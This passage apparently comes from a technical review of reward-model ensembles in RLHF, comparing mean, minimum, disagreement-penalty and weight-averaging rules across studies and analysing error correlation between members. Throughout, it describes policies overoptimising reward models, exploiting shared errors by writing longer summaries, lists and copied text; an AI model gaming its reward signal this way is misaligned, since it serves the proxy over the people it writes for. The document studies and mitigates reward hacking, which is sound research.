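Under best-of-n with 44-million-parameter models, all three rules raised the final gold score over a single model's by about 30% with correct labels and by up to 75% with 25% of the labels swapped. With the swapped labels, the mean still overoptimised, so its gold score fell at large n, while the gold scores of the minimum and the disagreement penalty did not. The fall was small compared with the gain over a single model. At n = 12,500, the response selected by the mean beat the one selected by a single model on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the disagreement penalty.

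The rules differed more under reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of prompts on which an ensemble beat a single model, according to the gold model, with 25% of the labels swapped:

| Method | Size of reward models | Mean | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
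| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With reinforcement learning, averaging the smallest models gave no clear benefit, since the results for the five single models have a standard deviation of more than three points.

Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward or penalising disagreement reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. With either rule, a KL penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which limited its performance. With noisy labels, the mean reached its best final score at a weight of 0.1, ten times the best weight for the other two rules.

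The members' disagreement helps to explain why the mean did worse. Disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean of noisy reward models, but by only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently found responses that only some members overrated. Averaging five scores divides one member's mistake by five, but a policy can still raise its reward by exploiting that mistake if it is large enough. These results don't show how much the policy also exploited errors the members shared.

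The best size for the disagreement penalty was far from the theoretical value. Hahami and colleagues derived a formula that multiplies the disagreement by 1/(2λ), where λ is the KL weight. For a KL weight of 0.01, the multiplier is 50, but Coste and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning the multiplier freely may compensate when disagreement is an inaccurate measure of the real uncertainty.

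Coste and colleagues concluded that the two conservative rules, with a small KL penalty added in reinforcement learning, practically eliminate overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, found that ensembles do not eliminate it.

Answers with better gold scores can still contain factual errors. In a sample of answers to a question about the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained on ensembles were less repetitive, but they put Seattle-Tacoma airport anywhere from 10.7 to 70 miles away.

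### Comparing the gain with the square-root-of-K rule

These experiments report gold scores instead of errors, so they test the square-root-of-K rule only indirectly. One way to connect the two is the model in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If quality has variance V and the score's error has variance v, the expected quality of the best of n is above average by an amount proportional to V/√(V + v). Replacing one model, with error variance σ², by an ensemble multiplies that gain by

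√((V + σ²)/(V + v)).

This is at most σ/√v, which is the square root of the effective number of models. The largest possible improvement from five members is then:

| ρ | Largest possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 124% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 4% |

If the gold scale's zero is the starting policy's average score, the 30% improvement with correct labels requires an error correlation below about 0.49. The 75% improvement with noisy labels requires a correlation below about 0.16, which would be surprisingly low for models that share a pretrained network and all their data. But the model with normally distributed errors doesn't fit the noisy case, because independent normal errors cannot cause overoptimisation. Part of the 75% probably arises because quality fell at large n with single models, a decline the ensembles largely avoided.

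The results for different ensemble sizes are also hard to compare with the rule. Coste and colleagues tried three, four and five members and found a noticeable gap between three and four, but in most cases very little difference between four and five. Under the square-root-of-K rule, the error would be 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45 times that of one model. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, it would be 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77 times. In both cases the fifth member should help about two thirds as much as the fourth, so neither prediction matches the reported pattern. The gap between three and four may just reflect which model was added. Distinguishing the two predictions would require much larger ensembles and a measurement of error.

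### Does disagreement find the errors?

The disagreement penalty works best if members disagree most where their average is most wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with an oracle, a reward model they had trained on a full set of human comparisons between summaries. For each pair of summaries, the oracle gave a probability that one would win. They drew random labels from these probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs. This noise is more realistic than swapping 25% of all labels, because close pairs get contradictory labels more often than lopsided pairs do.

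Gleave and Irving started each member from the same pretrained network with a new last layer, then fine-tuned the whole network. Most ensembles also used a form of bootstrapping in which, for each member, every comparison had an equal chance of counting twice or not at all. For every pair, they compared the members' disagreement with the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

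The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that the pairs ranked in the same order on both. Gleave and Irving report that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network, and suggest pretraining several networks instead.

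The explanation is plausible, but a low correlation doesn't prove it. If errors were independent, normal and equally large on every pair, the correlation would be zero even though the members shared no error.

Having too few members is a less likely explanation. If scores are normally distributed, the typical error in estimating their variance is about 100% with three members and 22% with 42, so using 42 members already removes most of the noise in the disagreement. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough, but 1,000 would only reduce this error to about 4%.

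They also used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons to learn from, with labels from people. Choosing the pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

### Sharing everything but the last layer

Running several reward models takes a lot of memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports that ten copies of a 2-billion-parameter model take up about 90 gigabytes, whereas one copy with ten last layers takes up 9.34. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested whether the smaller version protects against overoptimisation equally well. They trained one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three last layers, used the lowest of the three scores as the reward, and compared this with using the lowest score from three separate models. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model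 as the judge.

Training on a single reward model made the gold score rise and then fall, as usual. The network with three last layers avoided much of the fall and reached a gold score similar to the full ensemble's, averaged over three seeds. It also needed only one pass over the preference data, while each separate model was trained for three.

Fine-tuning separate copies of one pretrained network may add too little variety to matter, as Gleave and Irving suspected, or three members may be too few to show a difference. Ahmed and colleagues chose three because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between three and four. The reinforcement-learning runs used only the ensemble's minimum reward, so they don't show whether averaging would still help when members share this much.

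### Averaging weights instead of scores

Another way to save computation is to average the members' weights into a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this with reward models that scored summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels. The members came from the same pretrained network but were trained on the data in different orders, with slightly different learning rates and dropout settings. Some also started from different checkpoints of one earlier fine-tuning run.

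Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network, but it works here because fine-tuning moves the members only a short way from their common starting point. For small changes in the weights, a network's score changes almost linearly, so a network with the averaged weights gives nearly the average of the members' scores. With uncorrupted labels, averaging the weights and averaging the scores had about the same accuracy.

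To see where averaging weights and averaging scores differ, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and trained two reward models. These models agreed with roughly 45–49% of the swapped labels. Models that ignored the swapped labels would have agreed with only about 23%, judging by the two models' accuracy of about 77% on held-out pairs, so the two models had memorised many of the mistakes. Averaging the weights reduced this memorisation more than averaging the scores did. Weight averaging was also slightly less accurate on correctly labelled training pairs, and more accurate on summaries from other language models. The accuracies plotted for those summaries are all around 71% and within about one percentage point of each other, although Ramé and colleagues describe weight averaging as far better there.

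Their explanation is that different runs memorise wrong labels in different ways. In a simplified model, suppose each run learns a feature of the text with probability p. The feature affects the score only if the network detects it and the last layer uses it. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging the networks' weights instead gives it a weight of p², because the averaged detector and the averaged last layer each contribute a factor of p. A feature that 90% of runs learn then has a weight of 0.81 instead of 0.9, while one that 10% learn has 0.01 instead of 0.1.

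If this is right, averaging weights removes more member-specific error than averaging scores does, but it doesn't remove shared error. If a wrong label leads every run to learn the same feature, that feature has p = 1 and keeps its full weight under both methods. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will too.

They also trained policies against the averaged models and scored the policies with a control, a larger reward model with separate pretraining. With two members, averaging scores still led to early overoptimisation, and averaging weights gave a higher control score. Averaging the weights of six members did better, and the resulting policy beat the best policy from a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons judged by PaLM-L, which had also supplied the labels. Because of the computing resources required,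 they averaged the scores of only two models in these runs, so the experiment doesn't show how well averaging the scores of five or ten would have worked. Averaging ten sets of weights delayed overoptimisation further than averaging six but didn't raise the peak control score, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

### Later comparisons

Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policy, and asked whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept collecting new labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, they labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and trained the policy again. They compared the newest reward model alone with an average of the models from all rounds so far, and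 with a single model trained on the data from all rounds.

With reward models of 70 million parameters, the ensemble mean was not significantly better than the newest model across eight seeds. Averaging the models' weights gave about the same result, and training one model on all the data worked best. With reward models of 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved the most and came close to the model trained on all the data by the fourth round.

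This experiment resembles the choice between splitting data among ensemble members and giving it all to one model. The members were trained on separate comparisons, which should have lowered the correlation between their errors, yet their average did not beat a single model trained on all the comparisons. The experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging, however, because the older members had learned from responses generated by earlier policies.

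*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used larger models, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy, and reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The policy still overoptimised against ensembles of four reward models, both when the ensemble took the minimum score and when it penalised disagreement. This doesn't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, who needed a KL penalty as well as an ensemble to stop overoptimisation completely. Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty as a separate method, so their ensembles probably ran without one.

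They blame responses unlike those in the preference data, because several members may overrate such responses together. A single reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only words that were plausible given the preference data, and on 58.1% when they contained other words. The share of these unfamiliar responses grew during training. The drop in agreement shows that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar responses, but Dai and colleagues did not measure whether the members make the same mistakes on them.

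Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compared several methods on Llama3-8B. Here the reward models learned from human preferences, and only the final judge, GPT-4, was a model. They pitted each method against their own, which penalises a change in the policy's internal activity. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method lost, so lower is better:

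| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| Single reward model with a KL penalty | 59% | 46% | 51% | 57% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Minimum | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Disagreement penalty | 59% | 64% | 49% | 40% |
| Averaged weights | 56% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

On all four tasks, the ensemble mean did better than a single reward model, and the disagreement penalty and averaged weights did better than the mean. Results against a common opponent don't establish how two methods would do against each other. Even so, a single reward model with a KL penalty lost less often than the ensemble mean on every task except summaries.

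## Experiments with human preference data

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons made by people and varied how much the members of an ensemble have in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differ only in their seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of web text used for training. Fine-tuning each model with five more seeds gave 25 reward models for every size and task.

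The experiments used two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. A fine-tuning ensemble consists of five reward models fine-tuned in separate runs from the same pretrained network. A pretraining ensemble consists of one reward model from each of the five pretrained networks, as Gleave and Irving had suggested. All the members learn from the same preference data, so averaging cannot remove the data variance in either kind.

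The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and summarising news articles without adding anything false. The reward models for the conversation task were trained on about 22,000 human comparisons. Those for the news task were trained on pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other, rather than on human preferences.

People supplied the labels for the first two tasks, but the researchers used other models to evaluate the results. One was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same data. Its preferences matched people's on 79.5% of held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, compared with 71.4% for the average 3-billion-parameter model. Because T5-XXL might make the same errors as the smaller models, the researchers also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model not trained on the reward data, to pick the better of two responses.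 They ran each comparison eight times in each order and took the majority choice.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points for Reddit summaries and 0.7 for conversation, but they often chose different responses. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretrained network and 26% of the time if from different ones. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time.

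This is an example of underspecification, where a training procedure gives reliable results on data like the training data but variable results elsewhere. Many scoring functions fit the same comparisons about equally well, and the seed determines which one training finds. Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, so these functions have similar accuracy on them too. Reinforcement learning makes the differences between the functions larger. During policy training on Reddit summaries, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

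The scores also show how much of a model's high score for its top choice is specific to that model. On average, the 3-billion-parameter models scored their pick from 64 Reddit summaries 2.21 points above a typical summary. Other models from the same pretrained network scored that pick 1.96 points above a typical summary, which is 11% less, and models from different pretrained networks scored it 1.68 points above, which is 24% less. These percentages are nearly the same for any number of summaries from 2 to 64, as one would expect if the scores are roughly normally distributed. In that case, the percentage equals the share of the variance in scores that is specific to the individual model.

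If averaging works by removing member-specific error, ensembles should help more where this shortfall is larger. The table compares the two, with the gain measured by T5-XXL when best-of-n uses the mean of five models instead of one:

| Task and size | Shortfall, same pretraining | Shortfall, different pretraining | Gain, fine-tuning ensemble | Gain, pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 220 million | 6% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
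| Reddit, 770 million | 8% | 26% | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Reddit, 3 billion | 11% | 24% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Conversation, 220 million | 8% | 22% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Conversation, 770 million | 10% | 21% | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Conversation, 3 billion | 12% | 19% | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The pretraining ensemble gained more in every row, and its advantage was greatest where the two shortfalls differed most. For example, with 3-billion-parameter models on conversation, both the shortfall and the gain were 1.7 times as large for models with different pretraining.

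The shortfalls also limit how much averaging can help. Under the normal model, averaging reduces the spread of the scores without changing how they vary with quality, so the expected gain in quality from best-of-n rises in inverse proportion to the spread. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, a fine-tuning ensemble of five should increase this gain by 5%, and a pretraining ensemble of five by 11%. Infinitely many pretrained networks would increase it by only 15%. The variance that would remain comes from quality and from errors all the models share, and agreement between models can't separate the two.

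### Win rates

Eisenstein and colleagues also reported win rates, the share of prompts on which T5-XXL preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. On Reddit summaries with n = 64, using the mean as the ensemble's score, these were:

| Size of each reward model | One model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
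| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

A larger model helped more than an ensemble did. Five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model. On conversation, with n = 32 and the largest models, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

In PaLM-2's ratings, ensembles were significantly better than single reward models on both Reddit summaries and conversation. The pretraining ensemble was significantly better than the fine-tuning ensemble only on Reddit summaries.

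A win rate can't be converted directly into a reduction in error, because the loss rate isn't an error in the sense of the square-root-of-K rule. Even a perfect scorer sometimes loses, since the starting policy's response may happen to be better. A perfect scorer wins only two thirds of the time with n = 2 and 98.5% of the time with n = 64. So a single model's loss rate of 14.7% doesn't imply that five independent models would lose 14.7%/√5, or 6.6%, of the time.

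Converting win rates into an error correlation requires assumptions about how quality and error are distributed. If both are normal and independent, and T5-XXL is always right, a win rate of 85.3% implies that one model's error variance is about 1.9 times the variance of quality. Five such models with uncorrelated errors would win about 95% of the time. The observed rate is 90%, which is consistent with correlated errors. But under the same assumptions, 90% also implies that the pretraining ensemble increased the gain in quality by 18%. That is more than the 11% inferred from agreement between members, and more than the 15% that any number of members could supply. At least one assumption must be wrong, so an error correlation calculated from these win rates would be unreliable.

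### Reinforcement learning against the ensembles

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and overoptimisation appeared. The table gives T5-XXL's average score for Reddit summaries as the weight on the KL penalty falls from 0.03 to 0.01:

| Size of each reward model | One model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
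| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse whichever reward the policy trained on. With 770-million-parameter models, only the pretraining ensemble still gained from a weaker penalty. With the largest models, the two ensembles ended up performing equally well, and both did much better than a single reward model.

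The choice between the mean and more cautious rules mattered little. In best-of-n, the mean usually did best or close to it, although the minimum and the disagreement penalty did slightly better with the smallest models on Reddit summaries. In reinforcement learning, the disagreement penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation with the smallest models, even when they had different pretraining. The T5-XXL score fell from −0.25 to −0.96 as the KL weight fell from 0.03 to 0.01.

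T5-XXL probably makes all these results look too good. It was trained on the same comparisons as the members, so it is likely to overrate some of the same responses. PaLM-2 judged only the policies trained against the 3-billion-parameter models, and its judgements showed more overoptimisation, with the win rate falling as the policy moved away from its starting point. An earlier test by Bai and colleagues had a similar weakness. They trained a policy against a reward model fitted to one half of their data and measured the result with a model fitted to the other half. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two models shared their pretraining data, so the test may have understated overoptimisation.

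### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies wrote. They found several ways in which the outputs had moved far from anything in the preference data, and averaging over separately pretrained networks prevented none of them. These policies trained against 770-million-parameter reward models:

| Task | What changed | In the preference data | After training against the ensemble mean |
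|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Answers written as lists | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | About 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Length | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Longest passage copied from the post | Slight preference for copying | Doubled |
| News summaries | Length and share of numbers | Not applicable | Both fell quickly |

The errors seem to have different causes. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, so every reward model could learn from its data to reward both. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Three of the five single-model policies also produced lists in about 50% of their answers, and averaging in the other two reward models didn't lower the ensemble's rate.

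The reward models may have scored the news summaries correctly. They scored only consistency, and a short summary with no numbers is less likely to contradict the article, even if the policy has dropped everything else that makes a summary useful. An ensemble can't correct for qualities that its models aren't meant to score. On this task, ensembles of either kind improved little on a single model.

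Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. They didn't test this directly. It may seem to conflict with their finding that the members disagreed more as the policy trained, but an invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters, when length is really worth nothing:

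| Extra characters | Error of the mean | Standard deviation between members |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.4 |

The members disagree twenty times as much about the longer response, but their shared error is also twenty times as large. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean would still leave the response overrated by 8.6 points. A policy trained against this ensemble will keep writing longer responses, even with the disagreement penalty.

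### Ten scoring layers on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, examined the ten scoring layers discussed earlier, which share one frozen network but give widely varying scores. The layers were trained on about 50,000 comparisons merged from seven open datasets, not all of which have human labels. On a scale of 1 to 20, the ten scores for a single response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Even a plain, correct answer about who created Superman got very different scores.

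Most of that spread has no effect on which response wins, because each layer's offset for a prompt cancels out. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured how much the ten layers vary in the gap between the accepted and the rejected response:

| Prompts | Variance of one response's score (mean) | Variance of the gap (mean) | Variance of the gap (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
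| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If a layer's deviations on the two responses were independent, the gap between their scores would have about twice the variance of a single score, or 8 to 11. The actual variances are far lower, so each layer mostly shifts both scores together. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of ways to measure reward models' uncertainty, warns that without regularisation such shifts can make an ensemble's standard deviation misleadingly large.

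The short training probably added to the spread. Banerjee and colleagues added nine of the ten layers after the network had already learned from the data, and trained them for 2,060 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. With their optimiser, each weight could move by roughly 0.01 in that time. Random starting weights in a layer of this width are usually about as large, so they could still strongly affect the final scores.

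The ten layers in this ensemble can disagree widely and still share a large error. On chat prompts, averaging them would cut the standard deviation of the gap from 1.5 points to 0.5. But all ten use the same internal features of the frozen network, so averaging can't remove errors that come from that network. The tiny variance on reasoning prompts shows only that the layers agree there, and they could all be making the same error.

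Averaging these layers also gave an unreliable training signal. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, against the mean of the ten layers. When scored by a larger reward model, 29% of the copies were no better than the starting policy. This share fell to 5% when the training objective discouraged moving towards responses on which the layers disagreed. All 80 copies used the same ten layers, so the variation between copies came from the randomness of reinforcement learning.

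In a later experiment with human labels, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network with 20 scoring layers on 9,691 comparisons from AlpacaFarm. This time they fine-tuned the whole network. The layers agreed with people on only 58.6% of held-out pairs. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies against one layer at a time and used the other layers to measure disagreement. With the loosest limit on how far the policy could move, 64.3% of the policies ended up worse than the starting policy. Subtracting a multiple of the disagreement lowered this only to 62.3%, but dividing the centred score by the variance lowered it to 4.7%. When they instead solved exactly for the best policy over 16 fixed responses per prompt, dividing by the variance lowered the risk only from about 29% to 24%. The disagreement evidently contains some useful information, but how much it helps seems to depend heavily on how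 it is used.

### Errors inherited from pretraining

The reward models in each of Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles had different seeds but the same architecture and source of web text, so they could share any bias that comes from either. Reward models built on different companies' language models vary more, and researchers have begun to trace which of their preferences come from those language models.

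Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave higher scores than those built on Gemma to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and lower scores to words about relationships, such as "love". When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words before any reward training.

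To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest early in training, narrowed, and then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap shrank as the data increased and was largely gone at about 100,000. Even then, a gap remained between each of them and Qwen, Alibaba's model. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's training method is designed to preserve the original network's abilities.

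Five reward models fine-tuned from the same Llama network would all lean the same way, and so would their average. Averaging Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would partly cancel this lean. Whether that would reduce error is less certain, because there is no agreed standard for judging one-word answers to such questions. But if annotators share a single view about freedom and love, at most one of two models that lean in different directions can match it.

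### Errors inherited from annotators

Mixing starting networks doesn't help with errors that come from the preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models built on Gemma and Llama networks of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data. They used a language model to rewrite responses, strengthening one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and changing as little else as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 of the resulting response pairs, with three people per pair.

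Averaged over all features and models, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 13% for list formatting. These figures are averages over the four models, so they don't show whether all four got the same pairs wrong. But independent mistakes can't fully explain an average error rate above one half, because random guessing would be wrong only half the time.

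Part of the cause is in the preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response used jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they chose that one 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models amplify small imbalances in the data.

Some of that amplification would occur even if the reward model were accurate. A Bradley-Terry model that fits a 54.4% preference for jargon scores a response with jargon only 0.18 points higher. But if two responses are otherwise equal, best-of-n picks the one with jargon every time. Ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the jargon-filled response by 5.8 when the KL weight is 0.1, and by about 46 million when it is 0.01. The same arithmetic could explain how a slight preference for longer summaries led to summaries that were twice as long.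 Averaging more reward models would estimate the 0.18-point advantage more precisely, but it wouldn't remove this amplification.

Changing the training data works better. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on added pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and the average over all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for list formatting, where the models had been no more biased than people before fine-tuning. The models' overall accuracy on a standard test hardly changed.

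### Why simulated judges gave better results

Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles with a small KL penalty practically eliminated overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues did not find this, and several differences in design could explain why.

The random label noise in the simulated experiments favours ensembles because part of the error it causes differs from member to member, whereas annotators' habits push every member in the same direction. Taking the minimum or penalising disagreement works by catching errors that only some members make. This may also be why those rules clearly beat the mean in the simulated experiments with reinforcement learning but made little difference with human data.

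The judges also differ. A gold model supplies both the labels and the final scores, while PaLM-2 did not label the human data. PaLM-2 could therefore penalise a habit that the reward models had learned from annotators. T5-XXL was less able to do this, and its results were correspondingly more favourable.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the gold score during a single training run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy close to convergence for each KL weight. A policy stopped partway through training may not yet exploit the errors that the ensemble members share. Gold scores also don't show which features a policy is exploiting. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the copied passages by examining the outputs, and a policy in a simulated experiment could have developed similar habits unnoticed if the gold model scored them highly.

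No experiment has changed these design features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The size of the reward models doesn't easily explain the difference, since both teams saw ensembles help with models of around a billion parameters. The number of candidates doesn't explain it either. Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, compared with at most 64 for Eisenstein and colleagues, which should have made overoptimisation more likely in the simulated experiments.

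## Measured error correlation among existing reward models and AI judges

A more direct way to measure error correlation is to compare trained models' outputs with a reference for quality and count how often the models err together. Few researchers have done this with reward models. Most measurements come from language models that act as judges or answer exam questions, and those results may not carry over to reward models all trained on one set of preferences.

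### Reward models

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab audited five open reward models: three built on a small network called DeBERTa, one on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. Two small language models wrote up to 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts. A sixth reward model, built on Llama and kept out of every ensemble, supplied the reference scores.

An ensemble of four models (two DeBERTa models, Gemma and Mistral) was equivalent to 1.56 independent models on one writer's responses and 1.49 on the other's, corresponding to average error correlations of 0.52 and 0.56. Pairs of DeBERTa models were equivalent to only 1.09 to 1.16 independent models, corresponding to error correlations of 0.83 to 0.72.

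The ensemble of four had a standard deviation of error about 22% lower than one of the DeBERTa models alone, compared with the 50% reduction predicted by the square-root-of-K rule. When each picked the best of 32 responses, the amount by which the score overstated the chosen response's quality fell from 1.19 with the single model to 0.80 with the ensemble for one writer, and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. Regret, the quality lost by missing the best candidate, fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The comparison used the same single model throughout, so part of the change may reflect which models were added to it.

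A second audit removed that problem by testing all 31 subsets of the five models. It used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check, so it needed no reward model as a reference. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. The ensemble of all five models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). With the prompt's offset removed, overstatement was 0.107 lower for the ensemble than for a single model (0.080 to 0.139).

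Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining all five. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. The plain mean selected a correct answer on 12 of those 44, while the minimum, the disagreement penalty and weights based on covariance each did so on 13. The best single model, chosen on separate data, did so on 9. None of these differences from the plain mean is statistically clear, though the best single model did overrate its choices by 0.104 more than the mean did.

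The second audit covers one mathematics task and one weak generator, whose answers were right about 3% of the time. A stronger generator would often give the reward models several good answers, which might make ensembles either more or less helpful.

### When the reference is a noisy judge

The figure of about 1.5 independent models may be too low, because the Llama-based reward model that served as the reference makes errors of its own. Suppose the reference gives a response the score q + η, where q is target quality and η is an error with variance τ². A member whose true error is eᵢ then has a measured error of eᵢ − η. Multiplying the measured errors of two members gives

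(eᵢ − η)(eⱼ − η) = eᵢeⱼ − eᵢη − eⱼη + η².

If η averages zero and is independent of the members' errors, the two middle terms average zero. The measured covariance is therefore ρσ² + τ² instead of ρσ². By the same steps, each member's measured variance is σ² + τ², so the measured correlation is

(ρσ² + τ²)/(σ² + τ²).

The table gives the measured correlation for different amounts of noise in the reference:

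| True ρ | τ² = 0.25σ² | τ² = 0.5σ² | τ² = σ² | τ² = 2σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

If the reference is as noisy as the ensemble members, the errors of even fully independent members appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and an ensemble of any size appears to be worth no more than two independent members. The amount of disagreement among members does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on the reference.

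In the first audit, the four members' measured error variance averaged about 1.7 on the first writer's responses. If 0.5 of that came from error in the reference, the ensemble was equivalent to about 2.0 independent models instead of 1.56. The size of the reference's error is unknown, so the 0.5 is only an illustration.

A reference that shares the members' mistakes instead makes their errors look less correlated than they are. Suppose the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the reference makes exactly the same shared error. Subtracting the reference's score from each member's score cancels that error, so the measured correlation is zero.

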